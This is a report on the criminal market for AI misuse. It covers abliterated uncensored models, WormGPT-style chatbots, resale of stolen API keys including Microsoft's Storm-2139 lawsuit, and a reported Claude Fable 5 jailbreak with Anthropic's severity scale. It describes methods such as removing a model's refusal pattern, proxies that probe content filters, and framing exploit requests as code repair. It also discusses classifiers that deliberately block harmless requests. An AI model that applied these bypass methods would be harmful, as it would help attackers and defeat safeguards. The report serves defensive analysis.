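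Abliteration needs no further training. Researchers have found that refusals depend on one pattern in the intermediate values a model computes while processing a request. If someone alters the parameters so that the model can no longer produce this pattern, it loses the ability to refuse.

People can then merge an altered model with others or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and the resulting models may not refuse requests either. Some models never had refusal training. Mistral, for example, released the basic version of Mistral-7B without it.

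Lin and colleagues wanted to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. They could not test every model, because the site held about 700,000 language models in June 2024 and installing each one took at least ten minutes. Instead, they looked at what the models were made from. Many models come with a note listing the parent model and the data used to make them. A model made from an uncensored parent and a collection of harmful examples is probably uncensored too, even if it isn't described that way.

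The researchers linked 17,104 models and their data in a graph. They started from 1,218 known uncensored models and trained a program to classify the rest. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. They checked 84 of these at random and confirmed every one. If the sample was fair, the error rate is unlikely to be above about 4%.

The count alone is weak evidence of crime. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, but the most popular, with over 19 million, was the basic Mistral-7B, which many people download for legitimate work. Altered models may also have legitimate uses, such as writing violent fiction or testing software for flaws.

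Lin and colleagues also found 52 applications on the web and 229 on GitHub that used uncensored models. Much of the activity was uncensored chat and sexual role-play, some of it involving children. A smaller part was help with hacking or malicious code. One web application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The researchers found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. But experienced members there were teaching newcomers to build their own replacements for WormGPT and FraudGPT and giving them the scripts, which takes customers away from the people who sell such services.

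### Why nobody can recall a released model

OpenAI shut down Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024 as part of its routine retirement of old models. Lin and colleagues report in *Malla* that WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working as a result. FreedomGPT, which used an altered copy of Meta's open-weight Llama model, was still running that March, as were three of the services that relied on jailbreaks. A service on a closed model can therefore also last for some time, but OpenAI could have ended those three at any moment, while Meta could not shut off the copy of Llama.

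A developer that finds a weakness in an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one don't need to install it. Users of ordinary software usually want a security update because the flaw puts them at risk. Here the flaw is that the model will help its owner with anything, so anyone who wants that will keep the old copy.

Deleting the file from the site where it first appeared also does little to help, because by the time anyone complains, other people have downloaded it, altered it and uploaded the results elsewhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also reached at least one of five other platforms. Licence terms don't reliably prevent misuse either, since at least a quarter of the open models behind the web applications were being used in breach of their licences.

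The services are easier to stop than the models. A chatbot that runs on somebody's server needs a host, a shop and a way to take payments, and any company providing one of these can refuse. These companies have often been slow to do so. *Malla* reports that WormGPT's shop was still online in June 2024, long after its announced closure, and that 150 of the 198 free chatbots remained available after the researchers told Poe and FlowGPT about them.

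A copy of an old model also loses value as closed models improve, but new open-weight models keep appearing, and sellers can switch to a better one for free. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg estimate that open-weight models catch up with closed ones on hacking and cyber defence tasks in 5 to 13 months, according to CNews' *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026).

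### WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT and Luciferus

WormGPT 4 appeared in September 2025. The Russian magazine Хакер (2025) reports that it cost from $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access, which included the source code. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. KawaiiGPT, released in July 2025, was free on GitHub. Its developers reported more than 500 registered users, a few hundred of them active each week, but nobody outside the project has confirmed those numbers.

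Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested both and called them purpose-built models. No one has shown that this is true of WormGPT 4. Its developers have not disclosed its design or training data, and Хакер notes that it may be a specially trained model or just a well-made jailbreak.

In the tests, WormGPT 4 wrote a script that encrypted PDF files on a Windows computer, with a ransom note and an option to send the victim's data out through Tor. Someone would still have had to rework the script to get it past standard defences. KawaiiGPT wrote a convincing phishing email and a script for moving from one Linux computer to another within a network. But it produced no working encryption for ransomware, according to Highload's *Хакери модифікували GPT для розробки шкідливих скриптів та проведення фішингових атак*. The tests show that the chatbots comply with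 criminal requests, but the published accounts don't compare their answers with those of a free uncensored model, so it is unclear whether they are any better.

Luciferus, a chatbot that Sophos tentatively linked to Qwen, appeared on the Exploit forum in August 2026. Help Net Security reports that the seller, who had joined the forum only in April, claimed to have his own model with 120 billion parameters. Subscriptions cost $22 to $47.14 a month on the service's website, less than in the forum advert, and Sophos could not explain the difference. The seller also offered to train a private model on a buyer's own data.

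Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. It returned source code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test is evidence that Luciferus answers such requests, but not that its answers are any good.

### What the leaked source code contained

Researchers usually have to judge these services by their responses, including any information they can extract with trick prompts. Positive Technologies and ITMO had better evidence because someone had leaked one service's source code. The article *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* in the newspaper Ведомости identifies it as a service called WormGPT that ran on Mistral-7B.

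The code contained a system prompt that told the model to play an AI without restrictions. The model drew its answers from publicly available articles about cybersecurity. CNews reports that two advertised functions were fictitious: automatic port scanning, which looks for openings in a network, and viruses that change their own code to escape detection. The service had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid.

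CNews relies on information from the company, and neither news report explains how the leak happened or when the accounts were counted. Still, source code is much stronger evidence of what a product contains than a chatbot's statements about itself, and the finding goes against the company's commercial interest.

Another leak concerned a product called WormGPT. In February 2026, a BreachForums user published what he said was the customer database of one of the two public websites that SOCRadar had described. It listed more than 19,000 users, with their email addresses, subscriptions and payment data. The operators have not confirmed the leak, but Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* reports that the published sample looked consistent with real user records.

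No published evidence shows that the two leaks came from the same service. They share a name, but several unrelated sellers have used it. One leak contained source code and the other a customer list, and their user numbers are far apart. They could still show the same business at different times or count its users differently. Without evidence of a link, it would be wrong to add the figures together or to apply the share of paying users in one to the other.

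### Fraud and convenience

Buyers of these chatbots face several kinds of fraud. Some pay and receive nothing, as happened with the first WormGPT, while others get a working chatbot that lacks the advertised functions. Almost all buyers pay for a model that the seller did not make. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst at the security company Solar, told Vedomosti that some customers may not know that free models exist and so think the "hacker AI" is unique. He also doubts that someone who has bought a tool for cyberattacks will go to the police for a refund.

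A customer who wants a phishing email and gets one may have little reason to care whether Mistral trained the model or the seller did, as the seller falsely claims. Oleg Skulkin, who heads threat intelligence at the security company BI.ZONE, told the newspaper that the main customers are beginners, and that a ready-made service saves them from getting around a model's safeguards or running one on their own hardware. He puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month and premium ones at $200 to $350. Running a powerful model at home can easily cost more than the cheaper plans.

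In 2026, SOCRadar paid one of the sites that use the WormGPT name and got access through Telegram within about an hour. The chatbot refused none of its requests. It wrote a program that records keystrokes, which SOCRadar says is easy to find on the web, and a working copy of Google's sign-in page for stealing passwords. The ransomware it wrote hardly worked. A beginner would have found some of this useful, but a competent programmer could have done better with free tools.

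How much a service helps therefore depends mostly on the model behind it. Removing a model's restrictions does not make it more intelligent, as Pryamukhin points out. A seller can make his service more capable by switching to a stronger open-weight model, without doing his own research, but his customers can download the same model. If they learn to run it themselves, they no longer have to pay him or trust him with a record of what they asked.

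## Stolen accounts and keys: the Storm-2139 case and the resale of model access

The strongest models are mostly closed, so using one requires an account. A criminal may not want to pay for an account or give his name, and he may expect the developer to shut it down within days. Stealing someone else's account avoids these problems and takes no skill with prompts.

### Where the keys come from

Owners publish many API keys by accident. A programmer may write a key into code that calls a model, then upload the code to a public website. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), from its lawsuit against a group of alleged key thieves, explains that criminals run tools that search for such keys. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* reports that about 12,000 working keys and passwords, not all of them for AI services, turned up in Common Crawl,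 a large collection of web pages that developers use to train models.

A key to a cloud account can be just as useful. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to models through the same accounts in which customers rent servers, so a thief who steals one for another reason may also gain access to a model. Researchers at the security company Entro left working keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in public places as bait. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes bots that found the keys, checked what each one allowed and tried to run AI models with them. The experiment shows that people look for such keys, but not how many real ones they find.

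Criminals also steal access directly from people's computers using infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other login data and often arrives inside a pirated game. The most useful item it copies may be a session token, which a website stores in the browser after someone signs in to keep them signed in. A thief who loads the token into his own browser can often skip both the password and the second login step.

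Okta, a company that sells login software, examined one collection of such data in *Signing in without actually signing in*. The collection came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and was released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026, as vendors often do to attract paying subscribers. Okta concludes that most of the computers held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google logins, which were on 4,144 of them and open Gmail as well as Gemini. Only 404 computers (7%) held tokens for Anthropic, and 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens had not expired. Okta acknowledges that even an unexpired token may fail, because its owner may have reset the account or restricted where it can be used from.

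The collection also contained 24 API keys that still worked. That is a small number for almost 6,000 computers, but the collection was a single free sample, and one key without a spending limit can be enough to run up a large bill.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes resellers that open fake accounts to collect free trial credits instead of stealing from customers. Kirk, of Okta's threat intelligence team, reports that Poison Claude, the discount service whose operator could read its customers' prompts, ran on $100 bonus credits from AWS. A configuration mistake by the operators revealed nearly 900 active users. Another reseller claimed to use the credits that AI companies give to start-ups, which can reach $350,000 at Google. Okta also saw more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for free trials at an AI video company, from only 251 internet addresses.

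With free credits, the company that gave them away bears the loss. This isn't strictly LLMjacking, but the buyer of a cheap key often can't tell whether it was stolen or draws on free credits.

### What a stolen key earns and what it costs

AI companies usually charge for API use by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not a session token. Kirk describes a software architect who opened his bill in April 2026 and found $25,000 of use he had never authorised. Okta also mentions a loss of $600,000 in credits at an AI testing organisation and a bill of nearly $1 million at another. These cases stood out, and Okta gives no figure for a typical theft.

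The thief probably earns far less than the owner loses. Kirk found AI access on sale for as much as 70% to 90% below the standard subscription price. Bitsight, the security company where Stevens works, found a reseller called CloseRouter with an even lower offer. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, CloseRouter listed the open-weight model GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official API. If a thief resold all of the architect's $25,000 of use at these discounts, he would take in:

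| Resale price | Seller's income from $25,000 of use |
|---|---|
| 70% below the official price | $7,500 |
| 90% below the official price | $2,500 |
| 95% below, CloseRouter's discount on GLM | about $1,180 |

So the owner loses between about $3 and $21 for every dollar the seller receives. These figures are rough, because nobody has published what happened to the architect's access and some of the discounts apply to subscriptions. A seller can still profit at such low prices because his main costs are the key, if he didn't steal it himself, and a server to relay requests. Almost all the rest of his revenue is profit until the key stops working.

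A low price doesn't prove theft, however. Anyone can run GLM on rented machines, and a reseller might save money by running a compressed version. CloseRouter also advertised commercial models at around ten cents per million tokens. If those were closed models, it could not have hosted them itself, so it would have needed stolen keys, free credits or some other cheap source. It might instead have sold a weaker model under a famous name. Help Net Security's account doesn't establish which of these CloseRouter did.

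Owners of stolen accounts can lose data as well as money. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) points out that a company's AI account may hold uploaded files, source code, customer data and old conversations. Rapid7, which sells security services, calls stolen AI accounts an overlooked market but doesn't estimate how many accounts criminals sell.

### Creators, providers and users

The best-documented case of resold access began in late July 2024, when Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. The keys gave access to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for using OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) reports that the original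 complaint accused three of them of building the operation and seven of using it.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (27 February 2025) divides its members into three roles. Creators wrote the tools; providers adapted and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels; and users made the images. The same day, Microsoft asked the court to accept an amended complaint naming four defendants. They go by Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri online, and Microsoft believes they live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

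The roles overlapped. For example, Microsoft's post shows Fiz as a provider, but the complaint says Fiz controlled the source code of the program that customers used, along with stolen keys.

Microsoft has described how the scheme worked, though no court has tested its account in a published ruling. According to Microsoft, customers installed a small program and used a form to describe the picture they wanted. The program sent the request to a reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of another service and forwards traffic to it. The proxy passed the request to Azure with a stolen key, so that it appeared to come from a legitimate Azure customer, and returned the picture. Users of the scheme didn't have to write any code, which the complaint says opened it to less sophisticated criminals.

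The program also helped people get past Azure's content filters. By default, Azure rewrites image requests to make them safer, and the program tried to prevent this. It also reported when the filter had rejected a request. Microsoft alleges that these features, together with the stolen access, let the group work out how to evade the filters.

A user experimenting like this on his own account would risk losing it. According to the complaint, Microsoft usually responds to suspected abuse by emailing the customer and, except in severe or repeated cases, letting them explain before it suspends access. If the key was stolen, that email goes to the victim.

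Microsoft says the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. The complaint accuses four of the seven users of making content that included sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The other three gained access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so some of the demand may have been just for free or cheap images.

Microsoft gave two accounts of how the group got the keys. Its post says members scraped exposed credentials from public sources. The complaint, published the same day, says that exactly how they obtained all of the keys is unknown, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data, so public sources may account for only some of the keys.

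Stolen access can last for weeks after a defender notices it. According to the complaint, the group used stolen keys from 26 July 2024 until at least 17 September, 53 days later, although Microsoft had discovered the problem by the end of July. Microsoft says it ended this use by cancelling the customers' keys and issuing new ones, but it doesn't explain why that took until September. One likely reason is that the group had keys from several customers and could switch to another when one stopped working. Microsoft also had to find out which keys the group held before it could cancel them.

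The complaint says cg-dot also adapted the Azure proxy for Google's cloud, apparently with stolen Google keys, and that Drago and Asakuri had versions for several other companies' AI services. Cancelling every stolen Azure key would therefore have left customers with other models to use.

### What Microsoft asked for, and what it got

Microsoft sued under laws against computer intrusion, circumvention of copyright protection, trademark misuse and racketeering, and brought two claims under Virginia law. In the copyright claim, it argues that using a stolen key amounts to breaking a lock on its software. If the court does not award actual damages, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It seeks the same rates in a separate claim against the people who supplied the tools. The trademark claim arises from a hidden label in the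 images that identified Microsoft as their source.

The complaint gives no total for the customers' losses and describes Microsoft's own loss only as more than $5,000, the threshold in the computer intrusion law.

Early in the case, the court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that the filings became public on 10 January 2025. Microsoft was watching channels the group used and saw people there guess who the defendants were. One post gave what its author said was Fiz's real first name. Other posts included personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs.

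The lawyers also began receiving emails, several from people Microsoft suspects of belonging to the group. One arrived the day after the filings became public and accused Drago of selling access to Azure. Another described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a criminal business that might be stealing millions. These figures come from an anonymous writer who was trying to get others into trouble, so they are poor evidence of the group's size.

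Microsoft presents this reaction as proof that its lawsuit disrupted the group and deterred its members. The posts and emails suggest that people were worried and had begun to blame one another, but they don't show that anyone stopped selling access. In the amended complaint, written some weeks after the seizure, Microsoft calls the defendants a continuing threat and predicts they would probably resume if they obtained more keys.

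Microsoft dropped its civil claims against one alleged member, who lives in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It also promised to add defendants to the lawsuit if necessary.

There is no public sign that any of this has led to a judgment, damages or an arrest. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions no later result, though it reports arrests or prison sentences in some other cases. Prosecutors may be working on this one in private. So far, the group is documented to have lost a website and the Azure keys it had been using, and Microsoft has publicly identified four people.

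### Brokered keys and a scanner that runs on them

New sellers were still entering this business in 2026. Sophos saw one offer "brokered" API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, meaning the seller acted as a middleman. Another advertised cheap access to several models. Both were new to the forums, but their posts quickly attracted interest and endorsements from other members. Such endorsements are weak evidence, since sellers can write them from other accounts.

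Storm-2139's customers mostly wanted images. A newer product, MONST3R-AI, uses stolen keys to look for ways into other organisations' computers. Bitsight found it for sale on a restricted criminal forum while studying underground posts from February to August 2026. Help Net Security reports that a buyer pastes in stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a spending limit and gives the program a list of targets. An AI agent then scans the targets for security flaws, and the owners of the keys pay for the usage.

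The seller claimed, citing his own dashboard, that MONST3R-AI had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify the number. In this kind of software, a "finding" can be anything from a way into the machine to an outdated setting, so even an accurate count would be a poor measure of how many machines an attacker could enter. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate.

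Help Net Security also writes that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training. A stolen key alone can't do that, because it gives access to the same trained model the owner uses. The program would still have to get the model to help, perhaps by presenting each scan as an authorised test. The seller's figures and Bitsight's reported findings don't show how often the models refuse.

The design makes the seller's job easier. He runs no model and supplies no keys, so OpenAI and Anthropic have no account of his to close. His customers have to keep finding keys, and Bitsight expects other criminals to start selling them specifically for scanners like this one. That forecast fits the way the Storm-2139 defendants allegedly divided up the work.

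### Why stolen access helps other methods spread

The risk of a ban discourages people from using jailbreaks on accounts in their own names, but it matters much less to someone with a supply of stolen keys. At Trim's price of $4 for a Claude key, replacing a banned key every day would cost about $120 a month, provided that each key worked and allowed enough use.

Buyers who use a customer's stolen key also avoid the checks at sign-up. Azure customers have to give accurate names and contact details, and Microsoft decides who is eligible to use its OpenAI service. Rapid7 says hijacked keys can also give criminals more capable models than they could get under their own identities. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use resold access to reach American models that aren't available there, so some buyers may just want an ordinary chatbot.

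According to the complaint, Microsoft gives certain trusted customers full control of its content filters and lets some approved customers turn off the monitoring that stores their prompts. Anyone who stole a key from such a customer could inherit those looser settings. Microsoft does not say that this happened with Storm-2139, whose users would have had less need for software that probed the filters if they could turn them off.

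When someone uses a stolen key in an attack, the developer's records initially link the attack to the key's owner. Kirk warns that this makes it much harder for investigators to trace the attack to its source. If the developer keeps the requests, it can still see what they contained and may notice, for example, that an accounting firm has suddenly begun to scan hundreds of websites. Okta reports that some AI companies now detect this kind of abuse, automatically log out the affected customers and remove their payment cards. If nobody monitors how the key is used and it has no spending limit, the owner may learn of the theft only when the bill arrives.

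## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak and the eighteen days that followed

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first time officials had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, based partly on how easily other people can obtain the method.

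### From release to return

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that got past all of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore give its user similar abilities.

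| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 10 June | A user of the ReHub forum claims to have got past Fable 5's restrictions |
| 12 June | The government issues its order, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

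The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises other developers to consider whether they need such checks.

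The government may have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before issuing the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration made this request and that chief executive Dario Amodei resisted. CNAS also writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's statement of 12 June doesn't mention such a request.

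### Amazon's report and the claim on ReHub

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the researchers presented a security test as a request to repair code. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

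According to ZeroFox, the separate claim on ReHub came from a Russian-speaking user who posted a jailbreak file. He said he had extracted Fable 5's system prompt within a day of its release, found weaknesses in it and written prompts that got round the restrictions on information security. ZeroFox doesn't report any test of the file. Extracting a system prompt is a small achievement, because Anthropic publishes these prompts and doesn't treat revealing them as a cybersecurity risk. For the same reason, the "leaked Claude Fable 5 configuration" that Trim advertised later that month may not have contained anything secret.

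Nothing published links the ReHub post to Amazon's report or the government's order. A third claim came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who said he had got past Fable 5's safeguards with disguised characters and fictional stories. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals, calls that jailbreak "alleged".

ZeroFox found no offer on Telegram of a jailbreak for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, though it found offers for other Claude models. It gathered its sources by the morning of 16 June, a week after the release, and the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three of those days. Sellers had little time to develop a jailbreak, and their customers could not have used one after 12 June. The lack of offers is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online. At least one member of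 the Exploit forum asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on the new models.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government published little of its case. According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Bove writes that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. These accounts explain why officials took the report seriously, but they don't establish how much the method helped an attacker. When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

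Anthropic argued that the method gave attackers nothing new. It found that many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, so an attacker would not need to jailbreak Fable 5 to find them. It also tested eight models on the one flaw for which Fable 5 had written exploit code. All eight could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's models in the test.

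This is a good argument about the software flaws in Amazon's report, but it has limits. Anthropic ran the tests itself, on a product it wanted to put back on sale. Flaws that weak models can also find show little about what a strong model can do. A better test would use Amazon's method on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe a test like this.

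Anthropic's account also became less favourable to the company over time. On 12 June the company described a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known flaws, and didn't mention exploit code. On 30 June it acknowledged the exploit demonstration but still called the episode routine defensive work. In July it published a list of what its classifiers should stop, which included writing exploits. One of Amazon's results therefore seems to involve a type of request the safeguards were meant to block, even if that particular exploit was easy to write.

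Outside observers were cautious or sided with Anthropic. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the jailbreak's severity remained contested, and took no side. Techzine judged the jailbreak "minor" at most but admitted it knew very little about the details. Resilient Cyber mentioned that the security specialist Katie Moussouris had reviewed parts of the report and discussed it on a podcast, but didn't give her reasoning.

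This dispute rested on a disagreement about what kind of jailbreak should justify taking a model offline. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to one. Part of this argument has theoretical support. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of protections can stop every hostile prompt. But the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find a prompt that gets through, which is what matters to a defender. CNAS similarly says that every model is vulnerable in principle, but that good defences can make attacks very difficult in practice.

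### The safety margin

Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four groups. Much of this work is "dual use", meaning that it can help both defenders and attackers.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
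| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow it |

If Anthropic set the classifier to block only requests that looked clearly dangerous, it would miss dangerous requests that looked a little more innocent. Anthropic therefore sets it to also block requests that are probably harmless. These extra blocked requests are the safety margin, and they include much of the low-risk group and some of the benign one.

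Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users. According to CNAS, a developer might accept this because defenders often have to overcorrect to withstand attacks as strong as the one the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026, and so catch harmless requests as well. That automated attack improves a jailbreak step by step, using only the model's responses.

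The margin also affects how much damage a jailbreak can do. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request was in the safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

A minor jailbreak might get Fable 5 to point out a well-known flaw, while a narrow one might get it to write exploits for one type of flaw. A universal jailbreak might get it to help an attacker at every stage of a break-in. In Anthropic's view, all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June were minor.

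Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing before launch. CNAS, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on, so its report doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, but it suggests that a skilled team could make progress quickly.

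FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested Fable 5 and three other models under identical conditions. It ran 1,000 random combinations of published techniques and 500 expert-guided combinations against each model (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). The researchers counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk, such as cybersecurity.

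| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The result is independent evidence that Fable 5 had unusually strong safeguards. It doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, because FAR.AI used only techniques that were already public. AI Frontiers reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search had found none for that model.

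### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic considered Amazon's method minor but worked with the government to train a new classifier against it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases and that, in the rest, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

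A high blocking rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that the classifier stops exactly 99% of attempts and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Repeated attempts are also easier to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks. But the 99% applies to the specific method in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that rewording made many blocked prompts work again.

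When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so someone who tried Amazon's method on the repaired Fable 5 might get similar help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards stopped the request. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the abilities that only Fable 5 has, but it also means the new classifier did little to reduce the total help available to attackers.

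Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The Resilient Cyber article describes one harmless request that was flagged. The writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and the classifier moved him to Opus 4.8.

The suspension stopped anyone from using Amazon's method on Fable 5 before the new classifier allowed the model to return. If any criminal had the method, this would have ended exposure within three days of the release, but there is no public evidence that one did. The suspension also cut off every legitimate user for nineteen days, which few developers would accept as a normal way to deal with a jailbreak.

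### What Anthropic promised

On 30 June, Anthropic made four commitments about its work with the US government:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the relevant officials and let them test the new safeguards.
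- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Some of this was already happening, as Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The new promises leave much open. For example, Anthropic doesn't give a deadline for "quickly" or say what would happen if officials found a problem and the company disagreed about its severity, as happened in June. Bove points out that Anthropic had commercial reasons to avoid another conflict, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the risk of another shutdown could have discouraged investors.

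Anthropic also promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to start work on a defence as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. CNAS also proposed a permanent government process, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity before officials chose a response.

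### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Such a process needs an agreed way to measure severity. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it was developing with its Glasswing partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the points to find its level.

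Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The score is highest if the answers could have severe consequences and either match a specialist's or greatly speed up a specialist's work. It is lower if many answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. If there is no gain, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

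Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that a method works for. A method that works on only one flaw scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the method into a working attack once they have it. The skill meant here is skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak can be high on either measure and low on the other. For example, it might produce expert hacking work but require a very experienced prompter.

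Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can get the method. A method can score zero if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. It gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be.

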